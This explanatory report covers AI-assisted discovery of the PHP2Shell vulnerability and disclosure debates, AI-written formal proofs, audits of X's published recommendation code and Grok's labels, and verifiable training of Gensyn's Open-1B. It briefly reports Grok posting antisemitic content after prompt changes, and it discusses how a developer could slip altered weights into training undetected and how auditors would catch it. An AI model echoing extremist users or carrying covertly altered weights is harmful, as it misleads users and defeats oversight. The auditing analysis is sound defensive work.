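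PHP's developers had already known about the underlying weakness for two years when the AI-assisted audits showed that it was exploitable, which made fixing it the Foundation's top priority. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the clearest recent gains are in exploitation. It also suggests that human expertise still mattered a lot, since earlier AI audits had evidently not led to a fix and Calif's succeeded with questions drawn from one person's knowledge of PHP's history. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026), published that May, describes another old flaw that Calif found in a similar way, by pairing AI models with human experts.

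### The leak and the attacks

After Calif's report, the developers spent 71 days on the fix. They shared it privately with large hosting companies before the public release, planned for 22 October. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the flaws' official identifiers began circulating online on 20 October, with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of the correct 9.2. The developers moved the release up by a day. Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the Foundation in September, published the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

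Many site owners acted before knowing whether attacks would work. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Other administrators looked for a stopgap. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected advice that included switching off PHP's tracking of file upload progress, which is on by default. One of PHP's core developers replied that only the update would fix the problem.

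Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day. Nearly all of them seem to have failed. GreyNoise runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that by 28 October they had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes, both by one attacker against machines that GreyNoise had deliberately made vulnerable. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), which covers the first five days, also found no mass exploitation. From Friday to Sunday, about 130 new IP addresses a day were sending attack requests, and the number wasn't growing.

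Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), in which an exploit "ravages servers". Part of the confusion is about what counts as exploitation. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), the security researcher Marcus Hutchins distinguishes targeted attacks by skilled groups from mass attempts with code that works only in a laboratory. The attempts he had seen himself were of the second kind.

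A secure default seems to have helped here. Modern operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who can corrupt memory still doesn't know which addresses to target. This protection is normally on by default, and several incident responders told Greig that it was holding attackers back. It gave site owners time to update, but the security company VulnCheck developed a way around it. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes a contest in which a researcher broke into an unpatched server in about 19 hours to claim $2,000 in Bitcoin.

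Updating was slow by comparison. On 22 October the scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about one million on fixed ones. The first figure somewhat overstates the exposure, because some suppliers add a fix without changing the version number. The fixes also didn't block the whole attack path. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that could again let an attacker run code if PHP was interrupted while overwriting a visitor's session data.

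How much harm the audit prevented is unclear. Two reports of the same root cause on one day suggest that others could soon have found it, and an attacker who found it first could have exploited it while no site had a fix. But the closures also did harm, and the publicity showed attackers where to look.

### Publishing when attackers have the same tools

Security researchers have long argued about how much to publish and when. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the developers, and both keep quiet until a fix is ready. This works only if outsiders can't find the flaw in the meantime.

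The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so secrecy protects users less than it used to, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Open-source projects produce many such clues, because developers discuss odd crashes in public and a fix shows which lines were wrong. After the PHP release, a researcher at the startup Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day.

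Madhavapeddy proposes releasing fixes faster. That gives attackers less time to act on a clue, which matters more when several teams are likely to find the same flaw. But PHP had reason to take some of its 71 days, because the memory code affects nearly every request. A rushed fix could have broken many websites, and their owners might then have gone back to the vulnerable version.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks coordinated disclosure worked. In his view, the secrecy largely held, large hosts had the fix early, and the wave of break-ins he had expected did not come. PHP's developers had also reserved the right to release the fix early if details became public, according to a notice quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026). The security analyst Adrian Sanabria says Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working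 exploits and did not publish them.

Amazon reported attempts to exploit the flaws from 17 October, four days before the release and three days before the identifiers circulated. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Theft would mean that too many people had the details, while independent discovery would mean that the wait left users exposed to attackers who already knew about the flaws. Either explanation favours a shorter wait, but only theft favours telling fewer companies in advance.

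Closing the source would not remove the problem, because attackers can analyse a finished program without its source code, as the InterBase case showed. They have also long compared closed programs before and after an update to see what the vendor fixed. Source code makes this work easier, so closing it may still delay attackers. That delay probably shrinks as models get better at reading machine code. The program's owner also gives up the help of outsiders like Calif and Wiz.

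### The burden on maintainers

AI auditing produces many reports that people still have to handle. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for maintainers, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson write that most AI-generated reports were at first "AI Slop", but that their quality improved markedly a few months into 2026. But when a dozen people run the same tools on the same code, they all find and report the same flaw. The guide says that projects now have the many eyes of Raymond's slogan, and that maintainers spend their time separating new findings from duplicates.

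PHP's security team published 15 vulnerability notices between 1 July and 21 October 2026. In the same period it worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about one a day. Few people understand PHP's internals well enough to judge a report about them, and the same people have to write the fixes, so even one a day is a burden, though OpenClaw's maintainers received almost 12 reports a day in early 2026. Whittaker notes that the Foundation is receiving more reports while its number of contributors stays about the same.

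Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend that people who report flaws do more of the work. They should privately send a demonstration of the flaw, a proposed fix wherever possible, and a test that would catch the same mistake later. Projects should state in advance which uses they support, so that they can quickly reject findings that depend on a setup they warn against. Aniszczyk and colleagues also caution that models exaggerate severity, partly because they lack information about how an organisation has deployed the software.

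AI can also do some of the sorting. PHP's team uses it to check reports and group those with a common cause, although a person makes every decision and works on every patch. This would not have settled the team's disagreement over how to respond to the memory report, which delayed the fix for two years. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

An audit that finds no bugs doesn't prove that the code has none, however good the auditor. Formal verification can prove that code has a precisely stated property. A programmer writes a specification, such as "this function never reads outside the message it received", and constructs a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Proving that the heartbeat code met this specification would have ruled out Heartbleed,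 because the bug made the code read outside the message.

The main obstacle to verifying software has been the amount of work it takes. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Language models suit proof writing because their mistakes do little damage. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. An AI-written code review has no such checker, so a person has to judge whether its reasoning is sound.

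On 22 October 2026, the day after the PHP release, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

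That is a strong guarantee within its limits, because it covers every input of the permitted size, including those no tester would think to try. The limits are narrow, however:

- It applies to the test programs. Another program could call the same library in a way that they don't.
- It assumes a single thread, so it leaves out errors that occur only when several parts of a program run at once.
- It concerns memory errors. A library could pass and still accept the wrong password.
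- It stops at a set input size, and a larger input could still cause a crash.
- It is for RISC-V chips, whereas most laptops and servers use other kinds.

The input limit could matter for a flaw like the one in PHP, because the two successful attacks on GreyNoise's decoys each sent about six megabytes of data. A proof that covered only inputs of a few kilobytes would not have ruled them out.

The specification can also be wrong. Kleppmann expects that writing it correctly will become the hard part as proofs become easier to produce. If OpenClaw's developers had specified that its Telegram adapter must accept exactly the usernames on the owner's list, Claude could have proved that the code met the specification without removing the flaw.

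## X's published recommendation code and what it leaves out

Anyone can download OpenClaw or PHP and run it to test a suspected flaw, but the program that picks posts for users of the social network X runs only on the company's servers. Outsiders who read its published code mostly want to know how it chooses posts, for example whether it favours accounts that pay. X is the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

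### The releases from 2023 to 2026

X, then called Twitter, first published recommendation code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk wrote that day that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Robison (2023) reports that Musk also hoped volunteers would help improve the algorithm.

The release did not include the trained models or the data used to train them. Arvind Narayanan pointed out in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the rules for ranking tweets are in those models, not in the published code. Kroll and colleagues had described the same problem for machine learning in general.

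Musk also said that Twitter would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours and publish substantial improvements in the public repository. Over the next two and a half years, the repository received two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. The second added 65,319 lines in a single change and connected the recommender to Grok, the language model made by Musk's AI company, xAI. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) slightly overstates the lack of updates by saying that the company never updated the repository.

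In January 2026 X published the code for a rewritten recommendation system in a new repository. Musk promised to include all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and to repeat the release every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). Citing security, X left out the numbers that determine how much each kind of reaction counts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such releases give a pretence of transparency and that nobody could really audit X with them.

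Later releases contained more. In May, according to xAI's notes, X added a small pre-trained model and a pipeline that outsiders could run. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to let third parties check that the published code matches what X runs. X published the weights on 13 August.

In the most thorough audit, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, analysed an earlier version of the code, from September 2025. They had started before X released the rewritten system, and X's help pages still referred to the older repository. Their findings therefore don't all apply to the code that X publishes now.

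### Walking backwards from the timeline

The 2025 repository has about 615,000 lines, mostly Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer argue that even someone who read all of it would miss most of what shapes the feed, because the weights, thresholds and prompts are elsewhere. They instead started with the timeline a user sees and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it.

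The researchers first listed the parts that X had publicly described as live or recently changed. They followed the connections from the code that assembles the "For You" feed to each listed part, to check that the current feed reaches it. They then traced every piece of information the part uses until they either found its origin in the repository or came to something X had not released, which they call a dead-end. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help locate definitions and trace references, and checked every claim against the code themselves.

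Checking whether the feed reaches a given part of the code mattered a lot, because X had rebuilt the feed in 2025 but left three older pipelines in the repository. By the researchers' count, the leftover files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 code doesn't define. All 36 were defined in the July 2023 version, though in the 2025 code they look just like settings that X withheld. One had let posts by verified authors reach a stranger without the usual sign of interest from someone in that stranger's network. Without the check, the audit would have reported this as a hidden feature of the current feed.

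Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect:

- Class I is fully inspectable, with both the logic and its numbers in the repository. For example, X measures an account's reputation with PageRank, which scores accounts by who follows them, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. The formula is 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank), rounded and cut off at both ends.
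- Class II is parameter-dependent. The logic is public but X sets the numbers elsewhere, as with the factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.
- Class III is interface only. A reader can see the program request something from a service or model outside the release, such as Grok's labels for a post, but not how that service produces it.
- Class IV is opaque. Only a name appears, like that of an internal table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra distribution.

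A single post can run into all of these. The researchers traced a reply from an account with a paid blue checkmark to a viewer who doesn't follow that account. About 35 sources can supply posts from strangers, and unpublished settings determine which of them run. The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours is fully visible. An outside model called Navi then predicts the probability of 15 kinds of reaction, and the program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The release has 30 weights, all set to zero by default, so the formula as published gives every post the same score.

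The program next multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply. That leaves 56.25% of the original score, if X uses the published defaults. Four filters based on Grok's labels may then remove the reply. If they don't, it joins a timeline that also includes a video carousel, whose code is missing entirely from the release.

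### Thirteen missing dependencies

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in code that the 2025 feed reaches:

| What an auditor can't find out | What is missing |
|---|---|
| How X scores a post | The Navi ranking model |
| | Phoenix, an alternative ranking model |
| | The services that score how well a post matches a viewer's interests |
| | The settings and data used to calculate reputation |
| Which reactions X rewards | The real values of the 30 weights |
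| How Grok labels a post | The prompts, the model and the program that stores its labels |
| | The definitions of the labels, including political inclination |
| | The identifiers that link a topic score to a topic |
| Which posts get extra distribution | The process that fills the table of evergreen posts |
| | The process that fills the index of evergreen videos |
| Who gets a gold, grey or legacy checkmark | The process that assigns them |
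| How X picks videos for the carousel | The code of the video product |
| Which parts run at all | The switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging |

There are good reasons for some of these gaps. Rivals could copy a ranking model, and spammers could write posts that stay just below a published threshold. But outsiders can't tell from the release whether either reason justifies a particular omission.

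The value of a single unpublished number can change the order of posts a user sees. Suppose the model gives a post from an account she doesn't follow a score of 0.80, and a post from an account she follows 0.65. With the default factor of 0.75, the stranger's post drops to 0.60 and appears second. If X has secretly set the factor to 1.0, the post keeps its 0.80 and appears first. The order flips when the factor passes 0.65 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.81. An auditor can learn from the 2025 release that X can penalise strangers' posts, but not whether the penalty is large enough to change the order of these two.

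### What the Grok integration hid

The 2023 code showed what kind of classifier flagged abusive posts and named its eight categories, but left out the trained weights. The 2025 code can attach 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post. Some are safety labels such as gore, spam and violence, and others concern quality, including a "slop score". The release doesn't define any of these terms. An auditor can read the filter that removes posts labelled as spam, but can't check how often Grok applies the label to legitimate posts.

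A label's name is weak evidence of what the label means. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of files from Meta's personal agent Muse, in which a "safety blocklist" of web addresses includes the BBC and New York Times sites.

The most sensitive of X's labels records whether a post leans left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics and it does not affect recommendations. No filter or ranking step in the release reads the label, which is consistent with the comment. But if X turns on a logging switch, the system records how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it served to each identifiable viewer. The release doesn't show whether X has turned the switch on or who uses the logs.

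Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would help, but auditors still couldn't reliably reproduce a label, because a language model can give a different answer when run again on the same post. X generates the labels once and stores them, so the researchers say auditors would also need the stored labels.

### Grok's published prompts

xAI has published instructions for Grok as a chatbot, though these are separate from the labelling prompts missing from the 2025 recommender code. On 14 May 2025 the Grok account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's message) and had bypassed the company's code review. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review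 every change, and began doing so that week.

In early July xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Anyone watching the repository could see xAI add the line and, after the posts, delete it. This was useful evidence that reporters would not have had a few months earlier.

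However, readers could not determine the cause from the published text. In a statement on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The update, which had been live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to echo extremist users, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

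Outsiders couldn't check that explanation. The repository contained prompt templates but not the program that assembled them, the users' posts that went into them, or a record of which version was live when. The model's weights and training data were missing too, so the public had to rely on xAI's statement that the model was not the cause. A prompt is also only part of a model's input, and two models can respond very differently to the same prompt.

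### What readers learned from the code

Readers still learned a good deal from the partial releases. In 2023 a file in a companion repository listed how much each predicted reaction counted towards a tweet's score. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) credits the data scientist Jeff Allen with finding the file. A like was worth half a retweet, and a reply that the tweet's author then responded to was worth 75 retweets.

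Messing writes that an ordinary reply counts as much as 27 retweets, and Engadget repeats the figure. Bekavac and Mayer equate it with 27 likes, which is half as much. Their figure matches the file, which gives a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5.

The 2023 code also gave subscribers to Twitter Blue, the paid service, an explicit advantage. It multiplied their tweets' scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for other viewers. Narayanan cautions that this doesn't mean their tweets got two to four times as many readers. A tweet that would have ranked 900th may still be too far down for anyone to see after its score doubles, whereas a small boost can bring a tweet into view if it was just outside the visible part of the feed.

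Bekavac and Mayer found that these multipliers were gone by 2025. The ranking model still receives the author's blue-checkmark status as an input, but the release doesn't show whether this raises or lowers the score. The code for push notifications also still included an older service that puts blue-checkmark authors first by default.

Messing found that Twitter collected separate statistics on tweets by Musk, its owner, and by prominent Democrats and Republicans, and fed them into its system for testing new features. That suggests engineers were watching how a change would affect Musk, but it doesn't prove they boosted him. Twitter soon deleted this code, though the repository's public history preserved it.

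Reading the code also disproved some rumours, including early reports that Twitter was suppressing tweets about Ukraine. Messing traced the relevant label to Spaces, an audio feature, and found that it did not affect the ranking of ordinary tweets. People had searched the code for a suspicious word without checking which feature used it, a mistake that Bekavac and Mayer's method is meant to prevent.

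### The weights that X published in August 2026

The August 2026 release fills several of the 13 gaps, at least for the rewritten system. It includes the weights, the filtering rules and the code that X uses to train and run Phoenix, which is now the main ranking model. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the codebase grew 10 to 15 times larger.

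*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main numbers. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Marking a post "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, and reporting it −234. The factor for posts from strangers is 0.75, so in the earlier example the followed account's post would come first. Later steps could still move it, since X also ranks repeated posts by the same author lower and rearranges the feed for variety.

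X's code multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will react in that way. Many people applied the weights, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, to actual reactions and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large negative weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If the model predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

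The filtering rules help explain why some users suspect X of "shadowbanning" them, or quietly hiding their posts. Under some safety labels, followers still see a post but X stops recommending it to non-followers. An author whose regular readers keep responding could easily miss this. X is testing a tool that lets a random group of users download a summary of the labels applied to their accounts and posts over the past month, so they don't have to guess from the code.

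X has also continued to publish changes to its weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with Claude's help, found that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, in four steps. Bekavac and Mayer say releases should keep pace with production, and X's updates come close to that.

X has not published the trained weights of the live Phoenix model. Mick describes a new rule that stops counting predicted replies when Grok labels a post as fishing for them, but the public code omits one switch for this rule. Mick guesses that the switch is on but, like the auditors of the 2025 version, can't confirm his guess.

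### Comparing code with what users see

Most researchers study recommenders from the outside, by creating test accounts, collecting feeds that volunteers donate, or randomly assigning people to different feeds. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one team had read source code, and that team studied news apps.

These studies can show how a feed affects people, which no one can learn from reading the code alone. In an experiment by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), 4,965 American X users spent about seven weeks in 2023 with either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Those assigned the algorithmic feed used X more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on people's views.

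The experiment compared whole feeds, so it did not show which part of the system caused the conservative tilt. The tilt could have come from the choice of candidate posts, the model's predictions, or the boost for subscribers, if subscribers leaned to the right. The code gives researchers a list of mechanisms to test, but finding the cause would still require switching them off one at a time in the live system, which only X can do.

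Code can also suggest an explanation for a pattern researchers have observed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest. In the weights from August, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and the formula as Antipov describes it doesn't distinguish furious replies from friendly ones. Together, these could produce the pattern, though the large penalty for "not interested" would counteract it.

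The cause of a harm can also matter legally. Bekavac and Mayer point out that American and EU law protect platforms from some liability for what users post, but not for the platforms' own design decisions. Evidence that a boost for paying accounts caused a harm would be more damaging to a company than evidence that its users wrote harmful things. The US Supreme Court has so far declined to decide whether the American protection covers recommendations.

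Meßmer and Degeling (2023) similarly argue in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that reading the code can expose faults, such as a bias in how a program selects its input data, but that code alone isn't enough for auditors to assess risks that depend on how people use the platform.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, and it names the design of recommender systems as a factor. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can obtain data that a platform hasn't made public to study these risks.

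The researcher applies to a national regulator and must show, among other things, independence from commercial interests and the ability to keep the data secure. The regulator then sends the platform a formal request. If the platform doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, it has 15 days to ask for changes and must suggest an alternative. The Act doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer think nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it. Article 40(3) already lets regulators make platforms explain the logic of their recommenders.

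Published code makes such requests easier to write. Without it, a researcher might ask X for "the ranking algorithm", and X might object that it is a trade secret. A researcher who knows from the code that the model receives the author's checkmark status can instead ask for the scores of matched posts with that status switched on and off. Those scores would show how much a paid checkmark helps, and X would not have to hand over the model. For the political labels, Bekavac and Mayer would request the prompts and definitions, Grok's accuracy on each label, the setting of the logging switch and a sample of stored labels.

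Article 40 is narrower than open source in other ways. Messing published his analysis within about a week of the 2023 release without asking permission. A vetted researcher has to wait for approval, can use the data only to study risks in the EU, and may be unable to share what others would need to repeat the work. But X chooses what to include in a voluntary release and can stop publishing at any time.

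The legal right also depends on enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including failing to give researchers proper access to data.

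## Open-1B and the limits of reading code to judge a trained model

X has not published the trained weights of its live ranking model, so outsiders can't test how that model scores a post. Some developers of language models have published their weights, training data and a log of the training run. Open-1B, a small language model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026, goes further. Its developers designed it so that anyone can repeat a step of its training on ordinary hardware and check the result bit for bit. Open-1B shows how much outsiders can learn about a trained model when its developer withholds very little.

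An outsider can learn almost nothing about how Open-1B will behave from its code alone. The program that runs a language model is short, and much the same for every model of a given design. It turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word. If someone swapped Open-1B's 1.61 billion weights for those of an identically shaped model that insults its users, the same code would produce completely different behaviour. The training code reveals little more, as Kroll and colleagues pointed out, because it works the same way on medical textbooks and on spam.

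Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that the comparison with open-source software fails here. Programmers write source code for people to read and edit, so a reviewer can usually connect a line to what the program does. A reviewer of OpenClaw could point to the line that accepted usernames, but nobody can point to the weight that makes a model obey a malicious email.

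### What weights, data and checkpoints add

Published weights let outsiders privately run any test on the model, as often as they like. Outsiders can also measure activity inside the model, retrain it, and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Tan and colleagues somewhat understate this when they write that outsiders with only the weights can merely observe outputs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, requires direct access to the weights.

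Outsiders can search published data for specific problems, such as test questions that leaked into the training text and inflated the model's scores. If the training code is also published, a well-funded team can train the model again. In September 2026, Google engineers did this with Olmo 3 7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineers used Google's chips instead of the GPUs of the original run, and that their model matched the original on text that neither had trained on.

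That is good evidence that the published recipe produces a model of this quality, but much weaker evidence that the released weights came from that recipe and nothing else. Two models can have the same average scores and still respond differently to a phrase that no test contains.

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, help researchers find out when a behaviour appeared. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) describes a model that the OpenEuroLLM consortium released on 2 December with its checkpoints and training logs. If Prelude repeated a false claim, a researcher could find the first checkpoint that repeats it and look at the data used between that checkpoint and the one before. For now this works only for the main phase of training, because the consortium is still preparing the data from the final phase for publication.

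Some developers publish the record while training is still under way. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes a run of about three months on 18 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with the design, data and predicted results already on GitHub. A developer would find it hard to rewrite such a record afterwards. But to confirm that the weights after step 5,001 follow from those after step 5,000, an outsider would still have to repeat the step and get exactly the same numbers.

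### Why addition depends on order

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits, and add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- From left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.
- With the small numbers first, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

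Real chips keep more digits, but training a model requires an enormous number of sums. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips split it differently. The same training step on the same data therefore gives slightly different weights on another kind of machine, and the next step starts from those weights. Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic mode", but it guarantees the same result only on the same hardware.

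An auditor whose weights differ from the developer's in the last digits can't tell whether the developer cheated or the chips rounded differently. She could ignore small differences, but that would let a dishonest developer hide small changes.

### Replaying one step of Open-1B

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by using RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations. RepOps performs each sum in the same order on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, even when another order would be faster on a particular chip.

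RepOps removes other sources of disagreement. Some chips round once when they compute a × b + c and others round twice, so RepOps makes them all round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. Every machine can compute the same random numbers because they come from a formula that depends only on a starting number (the seed) and a position in the sequence.

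The data also has to arrive in a fixed order. The seed, 42, determines the order in which the program draws documents from four public collections. The program joins the documents into one stream and cuts it into windows of 4,097 tokens. Each training step takes the next block of windows, 1,152 of them for most of the run. Adding GPUs may change which GPU reads a given window, but not which step the window belongs to.

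Gensyn trained the model on 48 GPUs, eight in each of six machines. An auditor with a single device can repeat one of their steps as follows:

1. She loads the saved state from just before the step, which includes the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights.
2. She rebuilds the step's 1,152 windows from the seed and the published data.
3. She plays the part of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, and calculates the adjustment to the weights that its share of the data calls for.
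4. She adds these adjustments in the cluster's order. Within each machine, she goes from the first GPU to the eighth. Then she adds machines 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, combines the first two pairs, and adds the third.
5. She updates the weights and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. She compares it with the hash that Gensyn published for that step.

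A match shows that this step did what Gensyn declared. Without the fixed order in the fourth step, an honest run would fail the comparison.

### Nobody has reported an outside audit

The run took 80,957 steps. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds and would take a single GPU of the same kind about 22 minutes. Repeating the entire run on that GPU would take more than three and a half years, and much longer on a laptop. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many people each check a few steps, as programmers might each review one part of a large program.

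If an auditor reports a mismatch, others need to find out who is right. Gensyn's *Verde* describes an earlier system that narrows such a dispute to the first operation on which the two sides disagree, so a referee has to recompute only that operation.

The Open-1B paper reports no outside audit of any training step. Engineering problems split the training into seven segments, and each time the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint, it confirmed that the repeated steps produced the same hashes. This does test repeatability, but the developer was checking its own run. There appears to be no public count of the steps others have checked.

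A modest number of random checks would probably miss a single falsified step. Suppose a run has N steps, the developer falsified one of them, and auditors pick steps at random without coordinating. Each check misses the false step with probability 1 − 1/N, so the chance that k checks catch it is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k. With 100,000 steps and 1,000 checks, this is 0.995%.

The chance rises quickly if the developer had to falsify more steps:

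| Falsified steps out of 100,000 | 1,000 random checks | 10,000 random checks | 100,000 random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Coordination matters more as the number of checks grows. If auditors divided the 100,000 steps among themselves, 100,000 checks would cover the whole run and catch any false step. Auditors who picked steps at random would check many of them more than once, so the same number of checks would miss a single false step 37% of the time.

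A developer could compromise the model with a single false step that replaces the honest weights with altered ones. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that every later step can then be correct, because it follows from the altered weights. Checking individual steps would reveal the switch only if the false step were among them, though a large enough jump might also show up in a comparison of the checkpoints, which Gensyn published every 100 steps.

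Xia and colleagues tested whether auditors can do better by concentrating on steps that look unusual. They studied fine-tuning, where a client pays another company to adapt an existing model. The company has to seal its records before the auditor draws the steps to check, so it can't tidy up only those steps. The auditor then checks more of the steps with odd changes in the training error or the size of the update.

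This worked well for falsified learning rates and badly for skipped updates. The unusual-looking group contained nine of the 15 steps with a falsified learning rate, but only one of the 15 steps in which the company had skipped the update. In two tests with falsified learning rates, this approach cut the time for a full audit by 49% and 67%. In a test where none of the skipped updates looked unusual, it took 38% longer than picking steps at random.

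Auditors of Open-1B also depend on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call a proprietary library. According to Gensyn's documentation, the company's related tool for running models includes proprietary components that users download from its servers. If auditors can't read RepOps's source code, they have to trust it, and a hidden fault would produce the same wrong answer in the original run and in every replay. An independent version that gave identical results would largely remove this worry.

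### Five times slower, or nearly seven

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training is about five times slower than ordinary training with PyTorch, the standard software. On six machines, PyTorch processed 1,136,000 tokens a second and the reproducible version processed 217,500, not counting the time for computing hashes. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, the reproducible version processed 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The team expects to nearly eliminate the slowdown from hashing by moving that work onto the GPUs.

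Making training reproducible also lowered the model's quality. At the usual 16-bit precision, reproducible training on one machine was about 12 times slower than PyTorch, so the team used faster 8-bit numbers for most of the work. The model's training error ended up about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit PyTorch version with the same recipe, out of a total of about 2.6. Because training was slow, Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as the similar OLMo 2 1B. It averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

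A fivefold slowdown would stretch Marin's three-month run to 15 months on the same machines, which few developers would accept for the sake of an audit. Zingg and colleagues conclude that verifiable training works for models of about a billion parameters but isn't yet efficient enough for the most capable ones. They also reviewed alternatives. Cryptographic proofs that a developer followed the declared procedure take too much computation to be practical. Training inside protected hardware that certifies the software it runs has so far worked only for small models and fine-tuning, and it requires users to trust the chip maker.

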